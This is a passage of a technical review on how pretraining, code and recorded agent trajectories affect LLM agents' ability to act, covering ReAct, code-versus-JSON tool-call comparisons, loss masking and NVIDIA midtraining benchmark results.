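The dollar sign at the end of the text makes a command the most probable continuation. The software stops generation at the end of the line, runs the command and adds the real output, followed by another dollar sign. The growing text therefore resembles an ordinary terminal session. The gpt-oss models are trained to end a tool call with a marker, which serves the same purpose as the line break here.

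This harness also has to detect when the task is over. A base model may type `exit`, start a second task or start writing tutorial text, because command-line sessions in its training documents end in all these ways.

### Inferring what the author wanted

The person in the session wanted a running server, though no line says so. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that next-token prediction gives a model reason to infer such aims. His argument can be set out in five steps:

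1. People write for reasons. An author has beliefs *B* about the world and desires *D* about how it should be, forms an intention *I* from them and produces a text *U*.
2. The training data contains only the texts. A language model approximates their overall distribution *p*(*U*), without being told who wrote a text or why.
3. A large corpus contradicts itself, but a single document mostly doesn't, because it comes from an author with one set of beliefs and aims.
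4. The beginning of a document is therefore evidence about its author, and a model that uses this evidence will predict the rest better.
5. So a model trained for prediction may come to represent the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and these representations may then steer the text it produces.

The last step doesn't necessarily follow, because training could fail to produce such representations, or surface patterns might be enough for good predictions. Andreas claims only that current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations, and he bases this claim on experiments.

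In the simplest experiment, which he ran himself, Andreas generated 10,000 short documents by three kinds of artificial author. One kind believed a set of statements *A*, another believed a different set *B*, and the third believed both sets. He then trained a small language model on the documents without labels for the kind of author. From the model's internal state at the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for *A* authors, the model produced *A* statements 89 per cent of the time.

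The classifier result is a correlation, and a model could contain information about the author without using it. Setting the state and seeing the output change is better evidence that the model uses the representation, because it is an intervention.

Andreas also reviews a 2021 study by Li and colleagues that comes closer to command lines. It used text adventures and laboratory protocols, which mix actions with descriptions of the situation. The models' internal representations recorded the state of objects, in some cases with 97 per cent accuracy, even where the text only implied it. When the researchers edited the representation of a beaker from full to empty, the models stopped producing instructions to pour it out.

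His evidence on goals comes from a truthfulness test whose questions invite common misconceptions. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38 per cent of the questions truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58 per cent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent. The prompts changed the model's behaviour without supplying any of the answers, but the test measured only those answers, not whether the model internally represented the professor's goal.

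For a terminal session, the idea can be written as a sum over the goals *g* that the author might have:

*p*(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) = Σ *p*(*a*ₜ | *g*, *c*ₜ) *p*(*g* | *c*ₜ).

After the error saying that the address is already in use, one author would look for the program occupying the port, another would start the server on a different port, and a third would explain the error to readers. A base model draws from this mixture of goals, and an instruction or example at the top of the document gives one goal more weight. A base model's disposition is hard to describe in general because the goal it acts on varies with the preceding text. Andreas says much the same of his toy model, which as a whole had no coherent beliefs but could imitate an author who did.

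Andreas acknowledges that his account has limits. Some text, including text that programs generate, has no intention behind it, so the account fits the commands in a terminal session better than their output. The experiments cover what he calls "narrow slices" of belief and desire, and all of those on real text used English. He also notes that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, while planning algorithms may search many branches for as long as a problem requires. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but takes up context. Context was scarce in 2022, when models could read only a few thousand tokens, but the NVIDIA models in Singhal and colleagues' work can read a million. Andreas lists long-term memory and planning among the components that language models lacked, and a harness can supply at least the memory.

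### Plans without feedback

Before commercial tool use existed, researchers were testing whether models could act without being trained to. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) used VirtualHome, a simulated household where a character carries out steps such as "walk to living room" and "switch on television". The prompt contained one example task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task. The model wrote the entire plan without feedback from the simulator.

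Huang and colleagues evaluated plans for 88 tasks. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task, and the researchers separately checked whether the simulator could execute it.

| Source of the plan | Judged correct | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 49.4% | 25.9% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 64.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 77.9% | 7.8% |
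| GPT-3, 175 billion, with steps translated | 66.1% | 73.1% |
| People | 70.1% | 100% |

The largest model's plans got higher marks than the plans people had written. The comparison favours the model, because the people had to use a restricted interface with a fixed vocabulary, while the model could write anything. That freedom also explains why the simulator could execute so few of its plans. A model might write "open TV" where the simulator required "switch on TV". GPT-2 scored higher on executability mostly because it tended to repeat the example, which was executable, instead of addressing the task.

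The researchers then added software around the unchanged model. After each step, a second model compared the text with the 47,522 actions that VirtualHome allowed and chose a close match. The software put this action into the prompt, so the model wrote its next step after an action that the simulator could recognise. The software also chose the most similar of 204 tasks as the example. Without the translation of actions, executability for the largest model was 36.0 per cent, and without the choice of a similar example it was 60.8 per cent. The researchers removed one component at a time, so the differences from the full system show the causal effect of the software. Pretraining had taught the model to write sensible household plans but very little about VirtualHome's commands.

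### ReAct

The agent in VirtualHome could not tell when a plan had gone wrong. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a model the result of each action before it chose the next. The main tests used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, with no extra training. The prompt contained one to six records of people solving similar tasks, including their actions, the results and short written thoughts, such as a note that a spray bottle is likely to be in a cabinet. Thoughts did not affect the environment and only added text for the model to read at the next step.

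One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. A typical goal is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere, and a game can have more than 50 locations. For each of six types of task, the prompt included two complete games of the same type. Yao and colleagues ran the 134 test games with six different selections of examples to see how much the choice mattered. The model completed 57 per cent on average, with 48 per cent for the worst selection and 71 per cent for the best. Its best result was 45 per cent when they deleted the thoughts from the examples. BUTLER, an earlier system that had learned from 100,000 expert games for each type of task, reached 37 per cent at best.

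In WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million products, the model had to buy an item that matched a description. With one example in the prompt, it met every requirement in 40.0 per cent of 500 cases when it wrote out thoughts and 30.1 per cent when it didn't. A system trained by imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded in 28.7 per cent of cases, and expert shoppers in 59.6 per cent.

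Acting didn't help on every task. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the model could search for articles, look up a phrase on a page and finish with an answer. It answered 27.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 28.7 per cent for the same model without tools. In a sample of the failures, Yao and colleagues attributed 47 per cent to faulty reasoning, including loops of repeated thoughts and actions, and 23 per cent to searches that returned nothing useful. PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three simpler prompts, so at the time only a very large model could learn this way of working from a few examples.

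*ReAct* also reports better results with GPT-3 than with PaLM. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) gives the ALFWorld figure as 78.4 per cent for the GPT-3 version text-davinci-002. Developers had trained that version to follow instructions, so its score doesn't show the effect of pretraining alone.

### What the examples supplied

Two complete example games of the right type help a lot. They show how to word commands, what order to do the work in and how to search a house. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) measured this effect in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* by changing the examples while keeping the test games the same. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games completed.

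| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two games of the same type, as in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| The same, with thoughts replaced by an uninformative phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| The same, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One game of the same type and one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
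| Two games of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

When both examples in the prompt came from a different type of task, every model failed almost completely. The content of the thoughts mattered less than Yao and colleagues had supposed, at least for the three GPT models. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly matching the new task to a similar one in the prompt, and that the models' success was not evidence of planning.

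Missing wording may explain part of the collapse. For tasks that required putting an object somewhere, the substitute examples came from tasks about examining an object under a lamp. An agent can solve those without putting anything down, so the examples may never have shown the game's wording for that command. A person who didn't know the wording would fail too. But wording can't explain everything, because the original examples had also supplied the plan. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52 to 9 per cent on tasks with two objects when the examples showed the same task with one object, although the commands were the same.

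These results are causal, since only the prompts changed, but they concern one game and models that had further training after pretraining. With ReAct's own examples, GPT-4 completed 23.3 per cent of 60 games, far below PaLM's average of 57 per cent on the full set. A prompt that looks like an unfinished transcript may work better for a model that continues documents than for one trained for conversation, but Verma and colleagues didn't test this. If so, the gap comes from how well the prompt suits each model, and GPT-4's low score with ReAct's format doesn't show that it was worse at the task itself.

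Thorsten Ball's agent needed no such examples, because developers had already trained its model to use tools. In the early experiments, tool use depended partly on the examples in the prompt.

### Testing base models directly

Comparing a base model with its further-trained version on the same tasks is the clearest way to see what pretraining contributes. *Towards Autonomous Agents* describes a rerun of ReAct on ALFWorld with small open models, several of them base models. Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model trained to follow instructions, scored highest, at 40 per cent. Its base model, Gemma-2-9b, did worse. The two share their pretraining, so later training is the natural explanation for the gap, though the result covers only one game and one pair of small models.

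A base model may be able to work out the steps of a task and still fail a full agent run because it drifts out of the required format or keeps writing after the task is done. APTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Qin and colleagues, avoids this by converting agent tasks into formats that base models can answer, such as multiple-choice questions. An item might give a bug report and the first few steps of a successful repair, then offer several possible next steps. A tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to these options and take the most probable as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write a valid tool call or stop at the right moment.

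Such a question tests one decision from a sound starting position. In a real run, the model has to continue from the results of its own earlier steps. Suppose it chooses an acceptable action 90 per cent of the time, the steps are independent and no mistake can be repaired. It then completes a 20-step task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the true figure may be much higher, but a good score on single steps still doesn't establish that a model can complete a long task.

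Researchers disagree about whether tests of base models predict how good an agent will be after further training. Singhal and colleagues tried several other measures, including how well a base model predicts unseen code and how well it can reconstruct a file from its history of changes. The scores improved with extra training on software data, but they didn't follow the later agent results closely enough to guide decisions about that training. Even a close match would only be a correlation, since a model may do well on both kinds of test because it is larger or had better data in general.

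The term "base model" is also becoming less informative. Youtu-LLM's pretraining data includes 200 billion tokens of trajectories from agent runs, out of about 11 trillion tokens in total. The Youtu-LLM Team compares its base model with others on agent benchmarks and reports a clear lead for its size. Because the model was trained on so many agent runs, that lead is not evidence about what a model learns from shell scripts and bug reports.

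### Changing the amount of code

If command lines and code in pretraining help a model to act, removing them should make it worse at acting. Comparisons between finished models can't settle this. Huang and colleagues had models write plans for housework, which people then judged for correctness. Codex, a model specialised in code with 12 billion weights, wrote plans judged correct 64.9 per cent of the time, against 49.4 per cent for GPT-3 with 13 billion. A benefit from code would be surprising for housework, and the two models' different training histories could also explain the gap. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the paper's standard errors give the 15-point difference a standard error of about 10 points. GPT-Neo, a general model with only 2.7 billion weights, did about as well as Codex, scoring 65.3 per cent.

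In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tested the causal effect of code by pretraining small models, of 470 million to 2.8 billion weights, on mixtures with and without it. Compared with text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent, both in relative terms, while performance on code rose about twelvefold. In the tests, the models produced answers, prose or short programs. They never had to act, read the result and act again, so we can only infer that better reasoning would make them better agents.

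Singhal and colleagues tested how further pretraining on software-development data affects performance on agent tasks. They took a base model with 30 billion weights and trained it on another 100 billion tokens of pull requests, whole repositories, commit histories and build logs, mixed with some of its earlier pretraining data. This version of the mixture contained no agent trajectories. They then gave the original and extended models identical fine-tuning for agent work. The extended model solved 60.5 per cent of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, compared with 59.7 per cent for the original. It also scored higher on a version with several programming languages (57.1 against 55.9 per cent), but lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks (18.5 against 22.9 per cent).

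Those are small changes in both directions, and the researchers describe Terminal-Bench as the noisier test. The extra training also used much longer documents than before, so document length changed along with the material. Most importantly, the original model had already seen a great deal of code, so the experiment measures what more code adds and provides little evidence about a model that had never seen a shell. Getting that evidence would require pretraining two models that differ only in their exposure to command-line material, giving both the same later training and running them in the same harness.

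## Do models act better through code than through purpose-made tool calls?

Pretraining two large models for such a comparison would be very expensive. A cheaper test is to have the same model write its actions in different formats. If models can act because they have learned from so much code, they should do better when they write actions in a familiar language, such as Python, than in a format invented for tool calls. Most recent models do score at least as well with code. But code would have an advantage even in an unfamiliar language, because one script can make many calls, store the results and pick out what matters.

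### The first controlled comparison

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three forms of action in 17 models. In CodeAct, the form the paper proposes, the model writes Python, and the harness runs it and returns the output or error message. In the other two, the model writes its actions in JSON or as text in a fixed format.

One experiment used API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, and asked for a single call per task. Loops and variables don't help with a single call, so the score depends on how well a model writes calls in the format being tested. The other used 82 new tasks, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning, that typically need several calls to several tools. The models got no examples and at most ten turns. The table gives success rates in per cent, with averages calculated from the individual scores.

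| Task | Models | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls | Eight open models | 25.7 | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| Single calls | Nine commercial models | 74.3 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Single calls | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 76.7 | 82.7 | 73.4 |
| Several calls | Eight open models | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Several calls | Nine commercial models | 38.4 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| Several calls | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

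The results on single calls only weakly support the familiarity explanation. The open models did badly with JSON, but they did as well with the text format as with Python. GPT-4 did best with JSON, and Wang and colleagues suspect that developers had fine-tuned commercial models to use it. If so, later training can make up for a format's rarity in pretraining.

On the longer tasks, GPT-4 scored 22 points higher with Python than with JSON, after scoring 6 points lower with Python in the earlier experiment. It also needed fewer turns, averaging 5.5 with Python and 7.6 with JSON. Its familiarity with the two formats was the same in both experiments, so the most likely reason for the reversal is that a script could now do more than a single call. Wang and colleagues count Python as the best format for 12 of the 17 models, but two of those were three-way ties, one of them at zero, and Claude Instant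 did better with JSON.

### Ten calls in one script

Suppose a user asks which of a company's nine customers in Leeds owes the most. One tool lists the customers in a town and another returns a customer's account. An agent that makes one call at a time needs ten calls, and the model runs eleven times, including once for the answer. With code, the model can write this instead:

```
customers = list_customers(town="Leeds")
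accounts = [get_account(c["id"]) for c in customers]
top = max(accounts, key=lambda a: a["balance"])
print(top["name"], top["balance"])
```

The harness runs the script and returns one line, and the model then writes its answer, so the model runs twice. Many APIs also let a model request several independent calls in one response, and with that method this task takes three runs. The token counts below are based on an assumed 2,000 tokens for the opening prompt, 500 for each call with its result, and 300 for the script with its output.

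| Way of acting | Tool calls executed | Model runs | Input tokens over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 10 | 11 | 49,500 |
| Independent calls together | 10 | 3 | 11,500 |
| One script | 10 | 2 | 4,300 |

If each call depended on the result of the previous one, as when following a chain of managers to the top of a company, the model could not group the calls and would need eleven runs with tool calls but only two with code. This saving doesn't depend on Python being familiar, and a new language would save as many runs if the model could write it correctly.

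Scripts also have drawbacks. The model has to write `a["balance"]` before it has received any account, whereas an agent that makes one call at a time can look up the field's name in the first result. A script is also little use when the results need judgement. For example, to find which customer wrote the angriest letter, the model would have to read the letters.

### Cloudflare's argument

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, argued that familiarity matters when it introduced Code Mode in 2025. The product works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools. It converts those tools into TypeScript functions and gives the model just one tool, which runs TypeScript code.

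Varda and Pai argue in *Code Mode* that models have learned from the code of millions of open-source projects, but from only a small, contrived set of tool calls made by the models' developers. The special tokens around a tool call never occur in ordinary text. Varda and Pai compare tool calling to having Shakespeare write a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons. They also argue that a script saves the model from copying each result into the next call.

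Cloudflare's evidence is much weaker than its reasoning. It reports that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, through TypeScript, but gives no models, tasks or success rates. It first suggests that familiarity is "perhaps" the cause and later states it as the answer, without reporting any test. Cloudflare also sells the service that runs the scripts, and its post ends by inviting readers to sign up for it. According to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), Cloudflare's posts on Code Mode and a similar one from Anthropic report large savings in tokens, but none includes a coding benchmark.

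Code Mode still uses the supposedly unfamiliar format, though less often, because the model submits its script through a tool call. The premise that models have learned from few tool calls is also less certain now that some developers include billions of tokens of agent trajectories in pretraining.

### Newer models

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 function-calling tasks. Eleven did at least as well with Python as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 82.8 per cent with Python and 72.2 per cent with JSON. But the average for all 14 was slightly lower with Python, at 77.0 per cent against 78.6 per cent with JSON.

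GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini account for this, scoring 20 to 27 points lower with Python than with JSON. They tended to write a literal `\n` where the script needed a line break, which caused a syntax error. Without these three models, the averages are 82.3 per cent for Python and 78.0 for JSON. The three had surely learned from plenty of correctly laid-out Python, so familiarity with a language doesn't guarantee that a model can pass a working script to the harness.

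The functions in this test returned their own arguments, so a script had no real results to filter or pass on. That removes much of what makes a program useful and brings the test closer to measuring how familiar the models are with each format. In 52 tasks with chained calls, the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves. On these tasks, six models did better with Python, seven did better with JSON, and one did equally well with both.

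Python had a clearer advantage when a task needed very many calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tasks that needed up to 70, but never in tasks that needed 100. With Python, it made all 100, since a loop over 100 countries is no harder to write than a loop over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls even with JSON, so the limit depends on the model.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 119 tasks in a simulated workplace, where 42 tools returned realistic results. The models attempted the tasks with direct tool calls and with Python. The prompt either gave the names and types of the fields in each function's result or stated only that the function returned a dictionary or a list. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

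| Model | Direct tool calls | Python, results described | Python, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

When the models had descriptions of the tools' results, Python used 70 to 90 per cent fewer tokens than direct calls and improved success for all three models, though Gemma's gain was small enough to be chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with Python than with direct calls. Python was equally familiar and powerful in both versions, so these two models probably did worse because they guessed field names wrongly, as could happen with `balance` in the Leeds script. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, but the drops are too large to be chance.

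Other comparisons show smaller differences in success. Patel and colleagues (2026) report that restricting a coding agent to code execution changed pass rates by less than 3 points. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), agents with scripted tool calls used fewer tokens than agents with direct calls and did similar or slightly better work. Agents with only a shell did better than those with scripted calls.

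### Separating familiarity from expressive power

A full test would vary familiarity and expressive power independently:

| | One call per action | Loops and variables allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A Python function call | A Python script |
| **Unfamiliar** | A call in an invented format | A script in an invented language with the same power |

Most experiments that test code against JSON compare a Python script with single calls in a purpose-made format, so they change both the format and whether the model writes a script or a single call. The single-call experiment by Wang and colleagues changes only the format. Of the four possible combinations, scripts in an invented language are the hardest to find in published experiments.

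Al Mazrouei (2025) comes close to supplying them in *Anka*. Anka is a new language for processing tables of data, which the model learns from a guide of about 100 lines in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced valid Anka 99.9 per cent of the time. It solved all ten multi-step tasks in Anka and six of them in Python. So a model can write programs well in a language it never saw in training. But ten tasks is a very small sample, and Al Mazrouei designed Anka to prevent mistakes that Python allows, such as reusing a variable's name. Anka is also not wholly unfamiliar, because keywords like `WHERE` and `JOIN` also occur in SQL, the standard database language.

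A language's similarity to those a model already knows may matter more than the amount of training data in any one of them. In *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 turn requests into short programs. On one set of geography questions, it got 83.1 per cent right in Python and 61.9 per cent in a special-purpose query language. It did just as well in Scala, at 83.5 per cent, although Scala made up only 0.1 per cent of a large public collection of code, compared with 2.5 per cent for Python.

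In a harder test with calendar requests, GPT-3.5 scored 22.0 per cent in a special-purpose language and 63.9 per cent in a simplified version that looked more like ordinary function calls. Bogin and colleagues also tested part of the expressive-power explanation by compressing the example programs into single lines without named intermediate results. Accuracy on the calendar requests fell from 70.0 to 60.4 per cent, still far above the 22.0 per cent in the original special-purpose language. Familiarity and expressive power therefore both seem to matter, at least for a 2023 model that wrote each program without feedback.

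For agents that run code and read the results, the best evidence comes from Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. One of their languages was Brainfuck, which is deliberately minimal and has no named variables or functions. Without being told to, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. Claude solved 64 of 80 problems this way, and GPT-5.4 solved 79. When required to write Brainfuck directly, they solved 27 and 29.

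Access to a familiar language clearly helped, and both agents did well with JavaScript and Rust as well as Python. But these languages have the named variables and functions that Brainfuck lacks, so the comparison doesn't separate familiarity from ease of expression. Another result from the same study suggests that suitable building blocks matter a good deal. Given written advice to use a generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 problems. Adding a small library of Python helper functions to the advice raised that to 64.

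Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, came closest to changing familiarity alone. They kept the tools and the call format and changed only the names of tools and parameters. To find a familiar name, they gave the model a description, asked it for a name 32 times and chose the answer that had the most similar names among the other answers. With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right tool 68.6 per cent of the time on one benchmark, up from 58.1. Errors in which models made up a plausible tool name fell by 80 per cent.

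Some scores went down, however, and the gains may have come from the new names describing the tools better. On a second benchmark, names that two people with software engineering backgrounds chose as more intuitive helped the same Llama model nearly as much. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, so a leading model could benefit much less.

No published experiment seems to do the same with an agent's shell commands, though it would be simple to run. The harness could rename `ls` to `qv`, give every other command a random name too, and list the new names in the prompt, without changing what the shell can do. Another condition should use plain descriptions such as `list-files`, because random names remove meaning as well as familiarity. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) used a similar technique with Isabelle, a language for formal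 proofs, replacing its keywords with random strings.

Renaming the commands would probably reduce performance somewhat. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that hiding the names in a program made models worse at predicting what it would do, even when their line-by-line reasoning remained sound. But if a strong agent did almost as well with the renamed commands, its ability could not depend much on having learned the original ones. Pretraining might still have taught it something more general that works whatever the commands are called, such as checking which program occupies a port after an error.

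## What does training on recorded agent work add?

A model that knows which command to try after an error may still fail at a long task, which requires it to keep going for dozens of steps, notice when an edit hasn't worked and stop once the job is done. Few ordinary documents show anyone doing all of this, and Singhal and colleagues note that pretraining data usually contains almost no records of agents. Pretraining sequences can also be too short to hold a whole repository or a long trajectory. NVIDIA, for example, pretrains its Nemotron models on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. In an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories that the researchers collected for later training, about a third had more than 20 turns by the model.

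Published code also leaves out most of the failures and false starts, but developers can partly reconstruct the process from public records. *daVinci-Dev* turned about 10 million pull requests into 68.6 billion tokens of documents. Each contains the original issue if there was one, the full text of the files concerned, and the edits in the order the developer made them. This resembles the way an agent finds, reads and edits files. But the list of files came from the finished change, so the documents contain no false leads, and they don't show the results of running the code.

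Recordings of real agents supply these missing parts. The same team ran the language model GLM-4.6 in SWE-agent, a harness for software tasks, inside containers with the projects' own tests. Up to four attempts per task produced about 74,000 trajectories, totalling 3.1 billion tokens. Three-quarters of the trajectories ended with failing tests.

### From a trajectory to training data

For training, software turns a trajectory into one sequence of tokens. The record of the agent that repaired `prices.py` would include these parts. The last column shows which of them the model is trained to predict.

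| Part of the record | Source | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and a description of the shell | Harness | No |
| The question about the failing test | User | No |
| `cat prices.py` | Model | Yes |
| The text of the file | Shell | No |
| `python -m pytest test_prices.py` | Model | Yes |
| A report of 190 where the test required 180 | Shell | No |
| The command that edits the file | Model | Yes |
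| The second test command | Model | Yes |
| The report of a pass | Shell | No |
| The explanation and the marker that ends the turn | Model | Yes |

The *loss* is the quantity that training lowers. If *m*ᵢ is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for any other token, then

loss = −Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) / Σ *m*ᵢ.

This technique, called loss masking, leaves the excluded text in the context, so the model learns what to do after a test report but isn't trained to write one. In the formula for a terminal session, the mask keeps the sum for commands and drops the sum for outputs. The last row of the table trains the model to stop.

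When an agent runs, the harness supplies the tool results, which can be much longer than the commands that produced them. If tool results take up 9,000 of a trajectory's 10,000 tokens, nine-tenths of the terms in the loss come from text the model should never write, unless those tokens are masked.

Singhal and colleagues tested the mask by midtraining a model for 100 billion tokens with and without it, then fine-tuning both versions in the same way. The version trained with the mask solved 37.8 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.5 per cent for the other. The researchers suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs takes capacity away from learning the agent's own actions, but they didn't test that explanation.

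Whether to mask tool outputs during training isn't settled, because learning to predict them could also teach a model how a computer reacts. *daVinci-Dev* reports gains from midtraining without a mask, although its team masked user and tool text during fine-tuning. The paper doesn't compare this with a masked midtraining run, so masking might have made the gains larger.

A mask separates text by source regardless of quality, so a useless command counts as much as the one that fixed the bug. Developers therefore also have to choose which trajectories to use. The *daVinci-Dev* team fine-tuned only on runs that passed their tests but kept the failures for midtraining. NVIDIA reserves its best trajectories for fine-tuning and uses others for midtraining, after removing runs that looked up the solution, repeated themselves or never finished.

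Failed runs can still contain useful steps. *Youtu-LLM* cut failed coding runs at the first edit or test, had a model write a different action at that point, and added an assessment of the outcome. It kept failed research runs whole and appended an analysis of what went wrong.

### What trajectories added in NVIDIA's study

The midtraining mixture in NVIDIA's study consists mainly of material that people or ordinary software produced.

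| Material | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Pull requests, with linked issues and reviews where available | 40.8% |
| Whole repositories, with related files close together | 20.0% |
| Data repeated from pretraining | 20.0% |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% |
| Other long documents | 5.0% |
| Edits across several files and histories of single files | 3.0% |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% |

The researchers added logs because pull requests don't include the machine's responses. They kept the share of trajectories small because they expected a mixture made mostly of them to reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Other studies had found that very long fine-tuning can have this effect.

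The earlier comparison was between the original 30-billion-parameter model and a version trained on 100 billion tokens of natural software data. Singhal and colleagues also midtrained a third version on the full mixture, which includes trajectories. They gave all three the same fine-tuning, in a shorter and a longer form. The figures are percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over several runs.

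| Fine-tuning | Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion tokens | None | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| 33 billion tokens | Natural data only | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| 33 billion tokens | With trajectories | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| 100 billion tokens | None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| 100 billion tokens | Natural data only | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
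| 100 billion tokens | With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

After the longer fine-tuning, the model midtrained with trajectories scored 3.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the one midtrained on natural data alone. Both had the same amount of midtraining, so extra training can't explain the gap. But each model comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

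The Terminal-Bench results are inconclusive. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points. Adding trajectories appears to raise the score by 6.6 points after the longer fine-tuning, but much of that gap comes from the unusually low score of 18.5 per cent with natural data alone. After the shorter fine-tuning, the model without any midtraining did best.

In a longer experiment, the researchers continued midtraining with the full mixture to 500 billion tokens, starting from a version of the same model that could already read long texts. They again fine-tuned all the models identically on 100 billion tokens.

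| Midtraining tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 200 billion | 64.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| 300 billion | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified came in the first 100 billion tokens, but the multilingual score kept rising after that. Terminal-Bench again showed no steady trend. Midtraining also reduced the share of runs that failed by filling the context window, from 4.1 to 0.6 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. This experiment had no version without trajectories, so the gains can only be attributed to the mixture as a whole.

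Results for a model with 120 billion weights were more mixed. After 280 billion tokens of midtraining and the longer fine-tuning, its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks written from scratch, rose from 11.7 to 15.7 per cent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.9 to 74.3 per cent, but its multilingual score fell by 1.1 points and its SWE-bench Pro score by 2.1. The model's scores vary between evaluation runs by about two points on DeepSWE and one point on Verified and Pro.

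Natural data had a clearer effect on a narrower skill, reconstructing a file from its history of changes. The original 30-billion-parameter model reconstructed none of 198 files exactly, while the model midtrained on 500 billion tokens reconstructed 26.8 per cent of them. A smaller comparison traced most of this gain to the data on edits and file histories. Agents need to keep track of changes in this way, but scores on this test predicted later agent results poorly.

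### How large is the whole effect?

NVIDIA's comparison can't show how much agent training contributes in total, because every version of the model was also fine-tuned on agent trajectories. In the comparisons with 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning, even the model without midtraining had trained on about ten times as many tokens of agent work as the first midtraining run contained. The 3.0-point gain over that model's score of 59.7 per cent is therefore what trajectories in midtraining added to an already trained agent. Singhal and colleagues did not test whether longer fine-tuning would have done as much as midtraining.

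*daVinci-Dev* comes closer to measuring the whole effect. It tested models in SWE-agent after midtraining, without fine-tuning, and found that they could act as agents only if the midtraining mixture included recorded runs. A model with 72 billion weights, midtrained only on recorded runs (about 4.5 billion tokens, counting repeats), solved 47.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Adding the rebuilt Python pull requests raised this to 54.8 per cent. The paper gives no score for the base model before midtraining, so the size of the whole effect remains unknown. The recorded runs also came from SWE-agent, so the models were tested in a harness they had seen in midtraining.

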